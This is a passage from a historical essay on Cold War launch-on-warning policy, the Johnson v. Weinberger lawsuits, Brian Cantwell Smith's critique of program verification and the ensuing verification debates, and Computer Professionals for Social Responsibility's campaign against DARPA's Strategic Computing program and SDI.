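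If the warning system fails under launch on warning, the country may start a nuclear war that nobody intended, whereas if the command system fails after an attack, the war has already begun and the country may be unable to retaliate. Before a war, the command failure matters chiefly because an enemy who expected it might be tempted to attack. Submarines weaken this temptation because an attacker could not count on destroying them. Blair proposed a long-term policy of "no immediate second use", under which the United States would wait 24 hours after an attack before retaliating. Borning thought this would make crises much more stable, but he doubted that the command system could survive that long.

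### Thompson's moonrise

In Britain, Henry Thompson reached a stronger conclusion than Borning in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, an essay he wrote with a group called Computing and Social Responsibility. The essay criticized the idea of computers deciding by themselves whether to launch, using expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. NATO and the Warsaw Pact had recently placed missiles within eight minutes' flight of their targets, and Thompson thought this increased the pressure to automate the decision.

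Thompson argued that even if the computers never broke down and the programs followed their specifications exactly, the specifications would still be a problem, because the people writing them cannot list every situation in advance. His example was a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has paid for from the units used and sends a bill for the rest. The rule is correct and the program follows it, but a customer who has used nothing new receives a bill for £0.00. The billing company can apologize and correct the program, but after a mistaken launch there might be nobody left to correct anything.

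Thompson argued that it is foolhardy to rely on automatic decisions when the possible situations are too complex and dependent on context to list and mistakes cannot be corrected through ordinary use. Simulation does not help, he argued, because its writers leave out the same things that they left out of the specification. He concluded that reliable automatic launch on warning was not possible, "not now, not in five years, not ever", though computers could advise as long as people had time to check the advice.

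The last step goes too far, because an incomplete specification guarantees that some situation could fool the program, but not that the situation will occur or that people would handle it better. People who did not write the specification can also design simulations that include surprises. The argument better supports keeping people in charge while the specification is incomplete. NORAD's engineers could correct how the system treated the moon after 1960 because officers had rejected the false report. American procedures also left the launch decision to people, so Thompson's essay applies only to the extent that those people had too little time to do anything but agree with the computer.

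### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer professional from London, took this point to the American courts, prompted by the deployment of cruise missiles in his home town. On February 29, 1984, with advice and support from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), he sued Weinberger without a lawyer. The complaint, the main part of which Neumann published, defined a launch-on-warning capability as any procedures for firing nuclear missiles that could not be called back, in response to an electronic warning, before conclusive confirmation that hostilities had begun. Johnson asked the court to declare such a capability unconstitutional in peacetime.

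The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Johnson argued that the response time was too short for competent judgment by the president or his agents, so the procedure was essentially automatic. A computer-related error could then start a war that Congress had not declared and the president had not really chosen. In his case, computers were the likely source of the error and would also, in practice, make the decision. Johnson also made a claim under the United Nations Charter, which requires countries to settle disputes peacefully.

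The district court dismissed the suit in July 1984 because it raised a "political question". Under that doctrine, judges leave some matters to Congress and the president, including many military and diplomatic decisions. Johnson appealed, and three judges heard the case in San Francisco on July 10, 1985. The transcript of the Ninth Circuit's *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985) hearing shows that they took Johnson's theory seriously. When John Penrose, the government's lawyer, suggested that a nuclear strike would be limited in time, a judge replied, "It would be very limited in time for everyone." Penrose said that the issue was whether the matter belonged in court, not whether launch on warning was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the notorious 1857 ruling on slavery.

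Penrose argued that Congress had approved launch on warning by funding it. A judge objected that an appropriation does not count as approval. Johnson's lawyer, Claudia Brisson, conceded that Congress could remove the objection about declaring war by openly approving the policy, but she maintained that even Congress could not let the president delegate his judgment to a computer.

Penrose's case had weaknesses too. The judges pressed her on whether the capability existed or was only under development. She said it existed, but that the complaint might need amending to say so. Johnson did not plan to present evidence about the orders then in force. One judge asked whether a president would have to convene Congress before attacking the foreign airfield from which enemy bombers had come, and Penrose said no. A judge also thought the ability to respond quickly would be a powerful deterrent.

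Another suit, *Greenham Women Against Cruise Missiles v. Reagan*, met similar resistance in 1985, when a federal appeals court held that granting the plaintiffs' request would first require a policy decision that was not for judges to make.

By February 1987 Johnson had another case before the district court in San Francisco. According to Borning, this one alleged that the defense secretary was already operating a launch-on-warning capability and that, for lack of time, the president's powers passed unlawfully to subordinates. The dispute reached the Ninth Circuit again, and Judge Beezer wrote an opinion in 1988. No court ever declared launch on warning unconstitutional. The district court dismissed the first suit before trial, so it did not test Johnson's claims about computer error. On appeal, the judges had to treat the facts alleged in the complaint as true.

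### Launch on warning since the Cold War

The policy outlasted both the lawsuit and the Soviet Union. As a presidential candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create unacceptable risks of accidental launch. Barack Obama called for giving launch under attack a smaller role in nuclear planning. The National Security Archive wrote in 2019 that neither had changed the posture that makes launch under attack possible, and suggested that they may have wanted to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

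Less is known about the Russian side. Soviet officials at first thought their warning systems too weak to justify a quick launch. Defense Minister Dmitri Ustinov denied in March 1983 that the country was adopting launch on warning, but Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian strategy as the sensors improved. The National Security Archive read President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strong evidence that Russia still plans to launch on warning.

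Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examined a partly censored 2011 US Strategic Command instruction on the American warning system. It may since have been replaced, but Hayes considers its main principles still relevant. The instruction calls for both infrared and radar detection of long-range missiles, the safeguard that Garwin's plan would have dropped. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them.

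For short-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, commanders accept more false reports in exchange for speed. Hayes notes that this regional warning network uses some of the same satellites and ground stations as the strategic one, so a fault in them could affect both. In peacetime, an operator in the regional network must take two separate actions to send a missile report, which guards against sending one by accident. During a crisis, the site commander may require only one action.

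## Brian Cantwell Smith on what a proof of correctness proves

Launch on warning would have been less dangerous if someone could have proved that the warning computers would never raise a false alarm. Some computer scientists thought proof was the right way to deal with errors in programs. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, a talk he had last given in 1962, McCarthy (1985) compared testing a program on examples to checking a theorem by substituting numbers, and called it "a mathematical disgrace" that people still worked this way.

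In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if computer scientists proved all the proposed launch-on-warning programs correct, and he answered no. The Defense Department had by then spent many millions of dollars on program verification. Smith worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto and at Stanford, and belonged to CPSR, the association that had supported Clifford Johnson's lawsuit. He wrote the paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war at the congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War in Budapest in the summer of 1985.

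Some of Smith's reasons were practical. Researchers could prove programs correct only up to several hundred lines, a tiny fraction of what SDI would need. They could also prove very little about human behavior, so a designer who wanted a proof had a reason to leave people out of the system, even though people had caught the false alert of 1960. The designer could instead specify only how the machine responds to its operators, but then the proof might show that the system raises the voltage on a certain wire when it should, without showing that it launches a missile only if the attack is real. Smith dealt with these problems briefly and spent most of the paper on one that would remain even if the methods of proof improved.

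### Program, specification, model and world

Before people write a program, they must decide how to describe the part of the world it will deal with. Smith called this description a model. Traffic lights, for example, are based on a model in which a vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and crosses the junction within a certain time. But bicycles often contain too little metal, and Smith once saw a tractor that was only halfway across when the other road got its green light.

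Every model has to leave things out. A program that controls drug doses must account for the patient's weight and can ignore the patient's taste in music. But the drug goes into the whole patient, including whatever the model left out.

Smith used milk deliveries to show how a specification differs from a program, and the example can be extended to all four links of his chain:

- The world contains the actual streets, stores and trucks.
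- The model is a map on which stores are points and streets are lines of known length.
- The specification requires one delivery at each store and the shortest total distance.
- The program gives the steps: drive four blocks north, turn right, stop at the grocery store on the corner, and so on.

A program and its specification are both written in terms of a model, so a proof that the program meets the specification shows only that it is correct relative to that model. If a map omits a street closure, a program that plans routes from the map can be proved correct and still send a truck down the closed street. Logicians have a precise theory, called model theory, of how descriptions correspond to models, but Smith thought that nobody had a comparable theory of how models correspond to the world.

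Smith also doubted that the specification deserved more trust than the program. Specifications for real systems, like programs, are long, complicated and full of mistakes. When an attempted proof fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong, and in practice people adjust both until the two match. Smith therefore thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness, and wanted computer scientists to call it "relative consistency", since it shows that two formal descriptions are compatible.

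### The factoring program

Smith gives a purely arithmetical example of a program that is proved correct but does the wrong thing. Somebody wants a program that splits a number into two factors, and writes this specification: given a number *C*, produce numbers *A* and *B* such that *A × B = C*.

Suppose the program tries *A* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, stops at the first number that divides *C* exactly, and sets *B = C ÷ A*. The program stops only when *A* divides *C*, and it then sets *B* so that *A × B = C*. It always stops, because 1 divides every whole number. This proves that the program meets its specification for every positive whole number *C*.

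The user tries the program on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but gets 1 and 14, because the program gives 1 and *C* for every input. The proof contains no mistake, since 1 × 14 is 14. The user wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself but forgot to say so.

The repaired specification adds that neither *A* nor *B* may equal 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 would also meet this specification, because their product is 14 and neither is 1.

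Smith stopped there, but one could also require the factors to be whole numbers greater than 1. The only answer for 14 is then 2 and 7. But 13 has no answer, so no program can meet the specification for every input until somebody decides how to handle prime numbers. Attempting a proof would reveal this problem, because the prover could not show that the search always succeeds. Smith agreed that proofs are useful in this way. People who try to construct one have to spell out their model, and they often find errors in the process.

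### Why a proved program would have reported the moon

A few rounds of repair are enough for factoring because mathematicians know how whole numbers behave, but the designers of a warning system don't know everything that might appear on a radar. Smith argues that the program in 1960 behaved correctly according to its model, but that the model was too simple.

Suppose the specification had required a report of an attack whenever the radar registered many objects rising over the horizon on threatening courses. The system registered the moon's echoes as such objects, so a program proved to meet the specification would have raised the false alert. Trying to construct a proof would also have been less likely to expose this problem than the one with the number 13, because a model of the sky that leaves out the moon is still consistent.

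To answer the objection that careless designers are to blame, Smith imagined trying to write a contract for a refrigerator so precise that the buyer would be happy with anything that satisfied it. The contract might specify an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius, no more than 200 watts of power, and half a cubic meter of space. A cold plastic bag might meet those terms, as might a refrigerator that weighs more than a ton or hurls objects across the kitchen when opened. The contract might also exclude a good refrigerator because a customer has unplugged it or put a working toaster inside. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of 1985 did not have.

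The gaps are smaller in some fields than in others. Smith accepted that one can describe warehouse stocks or the approach paths of airliners fairly completely. Telephone companies can model the connections between callers very well, though not what the callers say to each other. He considered situations that depend on human intentions among the harder ones to model. A missile attack is such a situation, since the enemy would try to do what the designers had not expected.

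### Simulation, experience and people

Smith objected to simulated wars for much the same reason as Thompson did. A simulation also depends on a model, so it can show how a program behaves within that model but cannot test the model against the world.

This claim is a little too strong, as Thompson's version was, because outsiders can design the simulation. Engineers can also replay recordings from real sensors. A recording of one moonrise over Greenland would have exposed the 1960 fault even if no one had thought of the moon beforehand. But replaying recordings works only for events that have already happened, and no one had a recording of a mass nuclear attack.

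Smith thought that people come to trust programs mainly through experience, and he considered a proof "at best added insurance." The software for SDI would have proofs but no such experience.

Smith thought that people also reason with partial models, so a person who had a few seconds to decide whether to destroy Europe should worry us as much as a computer in the same position. But nobody expects people to be provably correct. We expect them to be reliable and to use judgment when their instructions do not fit the situation, and an army can court-martial a soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians. Some people suggested building responsibility into computers. Smith did not call this impossible, but he thought the artificial intelligence of 1985 was nowhere near it, and he expected that even a responsible computer would sometimes be wrong.

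Smith suggested that negotiators look for ways, in arms treaties, "to slow our weapons systems down". His argument supports this modest proposal better than it would support a ban on computers. In his account of 1960, the officers doubted the warning partly because Khrushchev was in New York and international tension was fairly low. The radar's model included neither fact, and the officers needed time to think of them.

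### The dispute of 1979

Computer scientists had been arguing about proofs of programs for years before Smith's paper. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) predicted that program verification was "bound to fail". They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, publishing it, simplifying it and using it in other work, rather than by checking a long chain of formal steps. This process exposes errors, but a faulty proof of the four-color theorem still survived for 11 years. American and Japanese groups also obtained contradictory results in topology, and neither could find the mistake in the other's proof.

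Proofs about programs get no such scrutiny, because they are very long and very dull. De Millo and colleagues imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line proof. They thought nobody would read it, even when the stakes were higher, as in missile systems. They also warned that designers who believe a program cannot fail will stop preparing for failure. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had already left out special provisions for run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

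The paper pleased some practitioners. In *Letter to the Editor*, Pomerantz (1979), a manager at a services company, thanked the journal for the first article he had enjoyed since joining the association in 1973, and said it had shown him why he need not look for formal proofs of his company's programs. In a later note on his own *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Leslie Lamport, who worked on methods of proof, said the paper made excellent observations but complained that it offered a choice between ignoring verification altogether and believing its most naive supporters.

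The argument about unread proofs is weaker now than when it was made. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to the critics, pointed out that researchers had expected from the beginning that proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, and had meant to have computers check them. De Millo and colleagues had considered this and wrongly predicted that an automatic verifier would reject every program of realistic size. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes the seL4 kernel, the core of an operating system, as fully verified in all its functions.

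But De Millo and colleagues also had an objection that does not depend on who reads the proof. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other takes an informal step. They added that a specification is a useful check only if people write it independently of the program, and it is no longer independent once they start changing each to fit the other. Smith's paper develops this part of their case. A computer can check 20,000 lines of proof, but that check does not show whether the specification describes what the customer wanted.

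### Fetzer and the angry replies

The philosopher James Fetzer caused a bigger controversy with *Program verification* (1988). He argued that one can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but not about programs that run on physical machines. He reasoned that knowledge of physical things always depends on experience, so no proof could guarantee what a computer would do, even in theory.

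Fetzer was concerned with the gap between a program on paper and the machine that runs it, and the chip that failed at NORAD in June 1980 is a good example. Smith was concerned with the gap between the model and the world outside the machine, as in 1960, when the American early-warning system mistook the rising moon for a missile attack.

Ten researchers, including David Gries, Nancy Leveson and Peter Neumann, wrote to the journal in protest. In their letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989), they called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee, and that Fetzer had ignored a large body of work on compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared their letter to the behavior of religious zealots. The editor, Peter Denning,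 replied that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

Both sides were too sure about whether anyone held the position Fetzer attacked. His main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, who wrote in 1969 that one could in principle deduce all the consequences of running a program from its text. Barwise quoted that sentence in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), a column for mathematicians. A reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that the quotation left out Hoare's words "in any given environment", and that when Hoare restated his principles in 1986, he added that all the actual evidence was against them. So Hoare was more careful than Fetzer suggested. But Paulson says that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification can replace testing entirely, and McCarthy came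 close to that view in his 1989 draft, where he described the goal of verification as eliminating the testing of programs on individual cases.

Barwise, a logician, thought both sides were confusing models with the things they represent. He saw program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. An astronomer can prove theorems about a model of the solar system, and the theorems are useful for predicting eclipses because the model is good. Engineers understand computers well enough to make very good models of them too, so Barwise did not think Fetzer's gap should worry people much.

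Barwise, citing Smith, worried more about the other gap. He distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which has to do its intended job with real users in real surroundings. He wrote that many so-called bugs come from situations the designers failed to anticipate, a danger he thought especially serious in air traffic control and SDI.

By 1990 Fetzer's position was fairly mild. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views* (1990), he accepted proof as one of several methods for judging whether software is reliable. He denied only that proof could guarantee performance or be the main method, and he wanted more testing where lives were at stake. Charles Martin, who had been quarreling with him online, replied that he could disagree with "effectively none of it".

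### Ladkin's criticism of Smith

Smith's paper attracted less anger, but the computer scientist Peter Ladkin examined it in detail in *Limiting Program Verification* (1996). He objected that Smith had drawn a conclusion about all computer systems from facts about some of them. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers deals with numbers themselves, so there is no separate world for a model to misrepresent. Smith had conceded that mathematics was a relatively easy case.

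Ladkin also rejected Smith's claim that every abstraction does some "violence" to its subject. A true statement that a jacket is red is no less true because it leaves out the size and the pockets. Ladkin further argued that if people could access the world only through models, they could never find out whether a model resembled anything. Since they evidently can find this out, he concluded, they must sometimes be able to describe the world directly.

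He also had a neat way of dealing with Fetzer's gap. An engineer can prove that either the hardware has failed or the system does what it should. The proof does not prevent a chip from failing, but if the system misbehaves, everyone knows to call the hardware technicians rather than the programmers. A specification can treat human operators similarly, by stating what the system will do if they follow their procedures.

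These are good objections to Smith's most general claims, but they hardly affect his argument about nuclear war. Ladkin agreed that requirements are the weak point and that no similar device protects against getting them wrong. He named the missile warning system as a case where people might be unable to establish precisely whether it did what its users intended.

Ladkin's example of the red jacket helps to locate the error of 1960 more exactly. The error was the false assumption that the listed causes of radar echoes were the only ones. A description that merely left out the moon would have done no harm. People can write down an assumption and argue about it, so the gap Smith described between model and world may be easier to work on than he suggested.

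### How much a proof is worth

McCarthy proposed a way of doing this, using the example of a program that controls airport landings. One specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs: it must not clear an airplane to land until its sensors report that the previous one has left the runway. Another requires that the airplanes land safely. A mathematician can prove that a program that meets the first specification will also meet the second, but only by assuming that the sensors work, that the pilots obey, and that no airplane is flying outside the system.

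A proof of correctness requires the designer to write down its premises, though it does not make them true. A designer who had attempted such a proof for the radar in Greenland would have had to state that only certain objects could produce the echoes it detected, and an astronomer reading that statement might have asked about the moon. This benefit is real, but it depends on the right person reading the proof.

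A medical accident shows both the limits and the value of verification. In the online exchange of 1990, Ralph Johnson of the University of Illinois defended verification with the case of a radiation machine that had killed patients. He would have had a single routine control the beam and reject any power above a fixed limit, so that one would know the program could never request a fatal dose. Leveson, an expert witness in two lawsuits over the accidents, pointed out that the machine had released the right amount of radiation, but without the filter that should have reduced it before it reached the patient. Johnson's limit would presumably have allowed that amount, since the machine needed it when the filter was in place. His routine could have met its specification and the patients would still have died. But Leveson also blamed poor programming, so a proof that the beam never came on without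 the filter might have saved them.

More recent evidence also suggests that proofs remove one class of error and leave another. According to Paulson, researchers who tested the CompCert compiler found bugs in its unverified parts, and the evidence suggests that bugs do not turn up in verified code. The developers of seL4 still test it to check the assumptions behind the proof, the system's speed, how it works with other software, and whether it offers the functions they intended. Leveson, who had signed the letter against Fetzer, wrote in a 2020 column that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", as the blogger egdaylight noted in comparing her with Smith. She also wrote that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, which would mean that even perfect proofs would prevent few accidents.

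The later false alerts fit this pattern too. A proof would not have prevented the June 1980 alerts, which a faulty chip caused, but it might have helped in November 1979 if a program error let the test data through. Smith's argument therefore shows that verification is insufficient, but he did not claim it was useless.

As with Thompson's billing program, how much this matters depends on whether anyone can correct the errors that remain. Smith mentioned that General Electric wanted to prove the programs in its washing machines correct, because one serious bug could wipe out the profit on them. A proof that removed half of the serious errors would be well worth having there, but under launch on warning, a single remaining error could start a war.

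## Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and its campaign

Smith was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which took doubts like his to the press and the public. It grew out of an electronic mailing list on nuclear war that researchers at Xerox in Palo Alto started in October 1981. One of them, Severo Ornstein, had begun his career on SAGE, a military-funded computerized air defense system. Researchers and graduate students from Stanford joined, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982. The founders also included the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Terry Winograd, a pioneer of artificial intelligence (AI). According to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, CPSR incorporated in March 1983, two weeks before Reagan called for a defense against missiles.

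*From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces CPSR's methods to Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members opposed nuclear war as medical experts. CPSR also copied the physicians' system of local chapters. Each chapter chose its own projects, while the original chapter in Palo Alto set the national agenda. Ornstein later thought this loose structure was a mistake, because computer people clustered in a few places and small chapters did not hold together. As a nonprofit, CPSR could educate people but not lobby for particular bills. At its peak in 1988–89, it had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members.

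Membership carried some professional risk. The organizers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because the military paid for so much of the research in their field. Xerox's managers did not support the activism, but they left the members who worked there alone.

In its first years CPSR debated whether to object to military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Suchman often led these discussions. Smith strongly favored technical arguments about the limits of computers, and most of the early public statements took that form.

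Computer professionals had already campaigned against missile defense in the late 1960s, when Daniel McCracken, later president of the Association for Computing Machinery, organized colleagues against the antiballistic missile system that the government planned to deploy. CPSR gave him its annual award for this work in 1989. The historian Rebecca Slayton compared the two campaigns in a talk that Kanakia reported for Stanford's news service in *Who Speaks for Science?* She said that people easily dismissed the arguments of the 1960s as pessimism. By the 1980s computer scientists had more standing, and the Defense Department was appointing them to its expert panels.

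### DARPA's plan for machine intelligence

CPSR's first large target was a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-term research that might help the military. In October 1983 DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years on computers that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. The agency chose three military applications to drive the research:

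- For the Army, a vehicle that would find its own way, interpret its surroundings and plan what to do.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" that would take on some of the work of flying and fighting when the pilot had too much information to handle.
- For the Navy, a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups that would forecast events, propose actions and explain its reasons.

DARPA justified the program with a story from a recent war about a radar that was supposed to follow aircraft automatically. Enemy pilots, who had the same model, approached in groups of four and then split off in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home found a simple solution, but writing it, testing it and flying it to the front took several days. DARPA concluded that the military needed computers that could adapt to surprises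 on their own. It gave missile defense as an extreme case, in which events would be very unpredictable and commanders would have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems.

### The assessment by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman

In February 1985, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published an assessment of the plan in the *Communications of the ACM*, the main magazine of their profession. The magazine *Computers and People* (1985) reprinted it. They objected to automating critical decisions, but not to military research as such or to the work on faster chips.

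According to Ornstein and his colleagues, DARPA argued that commanders needed computers because battles were getting faster, but had to rely on people because ordinary computers could not cope with surprises. Since people could not keep up without help, DARPA concluded that the country needed a new kind of computer. Ornstein and his colleagues accepted most of this argument but did not accept the conclusion, because a need for reliable decisions does not show that anyone can build a machine to make them. They wrote that in some situations there might be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans".

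Their main reason was that machines lacked common sense. People giving a friend directions to their house do not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tire, because the friend will draw on general experience. Nobody can say beforehand which part of that experience will matter, so the critics thought common sense was extremely hard to write down as rules. They judged that the expert systems of 1985 had less of it than a small child. They also pointed to the false missile alerts, which had ended safely because people with judgment had time to step in.

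DARPA's radar story supports the critics' premise as well as DARPA's own. The designers had not foreseen a simple tactic, and the military could repair the program only because the war lasted longer than the repair. A more adaptable radar might have kept track of the four aircraft, but the engineers would have needed a way to find out how it would respond to other tactics they had not foreseen. Greater adaptability makes it harder to write a specification for a machine and to choose the right tests.

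The argument about common sense is less secure because it depends on how good AI is at a given time. The critics' evidence came from the programs of their own day, though they wrote as if the difficulty would last. The argument about time does not depend on AI in the same way, since even a person with excellent judgment can do little in a few seconds.

### The director's answer and the response of researchers

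DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had already faced this objection in the Senate in April 1984. He and other officials acknowledged that a laser defense might have to fire at rising missiles so quickly that a computer would make the decision. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake, and Cooper answered, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said the answer had convinced him that he didn't want Cooper running the program. Ornstein and his colleagues quoted the exchange as a sign of how much officials expected of computers.

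Cooper's remark was probably not his considered view. Roland and Shiman found that he and his superior at the Pentagon privately opposed SDI because they did not think it could work. Cooper recalled that its technologies "were not going to be successful in my lifetime", and that he had moved as many of them as he could out of DARPA and into the new SDI office. At the hearing he was trying to defend the president's policy and grew irritated with questions he considered hypothetical. If the critics thought he believed in SDI, they were mistaken, but they still had good reason to worry about what senators were hearing.

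Mark Stefik, who also worked at Xerox in Palo Alto, took a more favorable view in *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985), which appeared in the same magazine five months after the assessment. He wrote that DARPA had spent about a tenth of its budget on computer science because it had always considered information processing vital to the military. Finn and DuPont cite his article as an example of supporters' argument that the program could change computer science for generations. CPSR also expected such a change, but feared it. Beusmans and Wieckert write in *Computing, research, and war* (1989) that the military had paid for most American AI research since about 1960 but did not tie it to specific products until the 1980s.

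Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had helped to build SAGE, shared some of the technical doubts. Both sat on a Pentagon panel that endorsed DARPA's plan in December 1984. They dissented from parts of its report, though neither wanted to stop the program. Brooks thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable", and he feared it would waste the talents of a generation of young scientists.

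Most researchers took the money, which DARPA was adding to the existing computing budget, so nobody had to lose a grant for somebody else to get one. In the first year, universities won 15 of the 39 research contracts and received about $21 million, or 43 percent of $49.1 million. Many researchers doubted DARPA's promises but considered them DARPA's problem, and worried more that a few favored laboratories would get all the contracts. The program cost about $1 billion over ten years. A review of Roland and Shiman's history, *ARPA and SCI*, describes the results as mixed, perhaps because many of the goals were premature. This is close to what Brooks and Everett had expected.

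### CPSR's work against SDI

CPSR's training materials for speakers linked the new campaign to the false alerts by describing SDI as "an armed early warning system". Officers had been able to reject mistaken warnings because the warning network only reported to them, whereas SDI would have to act on its own warnings within minutes or seconds.

Jon Jacky, who wrote for CPSR's newsletter, published *The "Star Wars" Defense Won't Compute* in *The Atlantic* in June 1985. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* (Jacky, 2023), a page introducing his old articles, he says he believes it was the first article in a popular magazine to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. In fall 1985 he reported for the newsletter on a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which national newspapers also covered. CPSR sent a slide show around the country, sold copies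 of the essays that Parnas wrote after leaving the SDI panel, and contributed to *Computers in Battle* (1987), which its executive director, Gary Chapman, edited with David Bellin. Parnas was an ally, but he did not share all of CPSR's objections to the use of computers in nuclear weapons.

CPSR applied Borning and Smith's argument about warning systems to a larger program, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Its members thought they had a duty to explain this argument because the public was enthusiastic about computers and had little idea how they failed.

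### The refusals on campus

The largest protest against SDI was a pledge by university scientists to refuse its funding, and physicists were the pledge's strongest supporters. It began on several campuses in 1985, and the organizers later merged the different versions. Vera Kistiakowsky, a physicist at MIT, told a meeting of physicists in 1986 that hundreds of scientists and engineers on more than 60 campuses had signed. By October the organizers claimed that nearly 7,000 professors and graduate students had signed, including almost 60 percent of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments.

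Kistiakowsky's summary, in the newsletter of the Forum on Physics and Society (1986), gives four objections to SDI's university program:

- Officials were presenting participation in the research as support for SDI. The presidents of MIT and Caltech had both protested against this.
- The government might classify the work and restrict who could take part or publish.
- Money for one narrow area was growing while support for other basic research had fallen by about 8 percent in a year, which would distort the country's scientific priorities.
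- Graduate students would have less freedom to choose their subjects, and might then find that their training was useful only in weapons work.

None of these objections concerned software. They would have applied equally to a defense whose programs worked perfectly.

Computer scientists also organized refusals to take SDI money. In late 1985 an assistant professor at Berkeley circulated a pledge in the computer science division. The *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*, has eight signatures, including those of the theorists Manuel Blum and Richard Karp. The signers called the program "technically dubious and politically unwise" and promised not to apply for or accept SDIO's money. They said that a defense able to protect the population was not feasible in the foreseeable future, but they did not mention software. In March 1986 the physicist Philip Anderson and others started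 a similar petition at AT&T.

These numbers are good evidence that many scientists opposed SDI, but they do not measure how much research it lost. Someone who had never intended to apply gave up little by signing. The most impressive figure covers only physicists, so it is weak evidence of what computer scientists thought of the software.

### Physicists and computer professionals as experts

In *Speaking as scientists*, Slayton studied how physicists and computer professionals tried to speak with authority about missile defense. Physicists described it in terms of fairly simple systems that obey physical laws, while computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce software. Members of both professions quarreled in public, but the physicists reached some agreement by appealing to natural laws. The computer professionals remained divided between theory and practice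 and never settled their dispute to the same extent.

Physicists could make their case against SDI more easily than computer scientists could, because they could calculate some of its limits. Given the Eastport Study Group's range for an orbiting weapon, simple geometry showed how little of the Earth one station could cover. No formula gives the number of serious errors in a program of 10 million instructions. One error per thousand instructions would mean 10,000 errors, but that rate comes from experience with other programs, and nobody could tell how many of the errors would matter in a battle.

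McCarthy used this difference against the critics. In drafts of a letter in *Computing for SDI*, McCarthy (1985) wrote that "no law of computer science" ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but that is weak evidence that a particular project will succeed. The critics based their case on what usually happens when people build large programs. Such evidence can justify strong doubts about a program that has to work the first time, though it cannot prove that the program will fail.

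### The charge of politics

McCarthy also thought that the critics were using their profession to serve a political cause. In his drafts, he named both Parnas and CPSR and complained that people were confusing SDI's scientific merit with its political desirability. In the finished letter, dated July 31, 1985, he wrote that the scientists were "speaking beyond their competence", and added: "Where there is a will to fail, obstacles can always be found." Cohen and Seitz, two members of the Eastport Study Group, made a similar complaint in *Star Wars Software* about Parnas and Herbert Lin, another critic of the software. They said each man was following "his own crusade" and answering his own concerns rather than the panel's report.

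This charge is partly true. CPSR's founders came together to oppose the nuclear arms race before SDI existed, and they chose to emphasize technical arguments after discussing the alternatives. The Berkeley signers also rejected a more limited defense because they thought it would speed up the arms race, an objection that better software would not have resolved.

Whatever the critics' motives, anyone could check whether SDIO had a way to test the whole system realistically, and even SDI's defenders admitted that it had none. People with very different politics also had doubts, including Brooks and Everett, who advised the Pentagon, and Cooper, who ran one of its agencies. SDI's supporters had their own interests, since the program paid for research, while CPSR's members were arguing against a large source of money for their profession.

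Motives affect which arguments people look for. An association that opposed nuclear weapons was unlikely to spend much effort on designs that might make the software easier to write. McCarthy's haste shows the same problem on the other side. His example of a large program that had worked at once was AT&T's telephone switching software. In a draft of July 28, he said it had about 10 million instructions, the same size he gave for SDI's software, but in the letter three days later he said it had 50 million lines. He did not explain the change in either document.

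### Effects on policy and the end of CPSR

It is hard to show that the campaign changed government policy on SDI. SDI's supporters were already complaining about Congress in the summer of 1985. The Strategic Defense Initiative Coalition's *A Proposal to Promote the Strategic Defense Initiative*, a fundraising and publicity plan from that period, reports that on June 20 the administration's request for the next year fell from $3.7 billion to $2.5 billion, a cut of about a third. Parnas had not yet resigned, and Jacky's article had only just appeared, so the argument about software can have played at most a small part in the cut. Congress kept increasing SDI's budget in the following years, though by less than the administration wanted, and the program cost about $22 billion over eight years.

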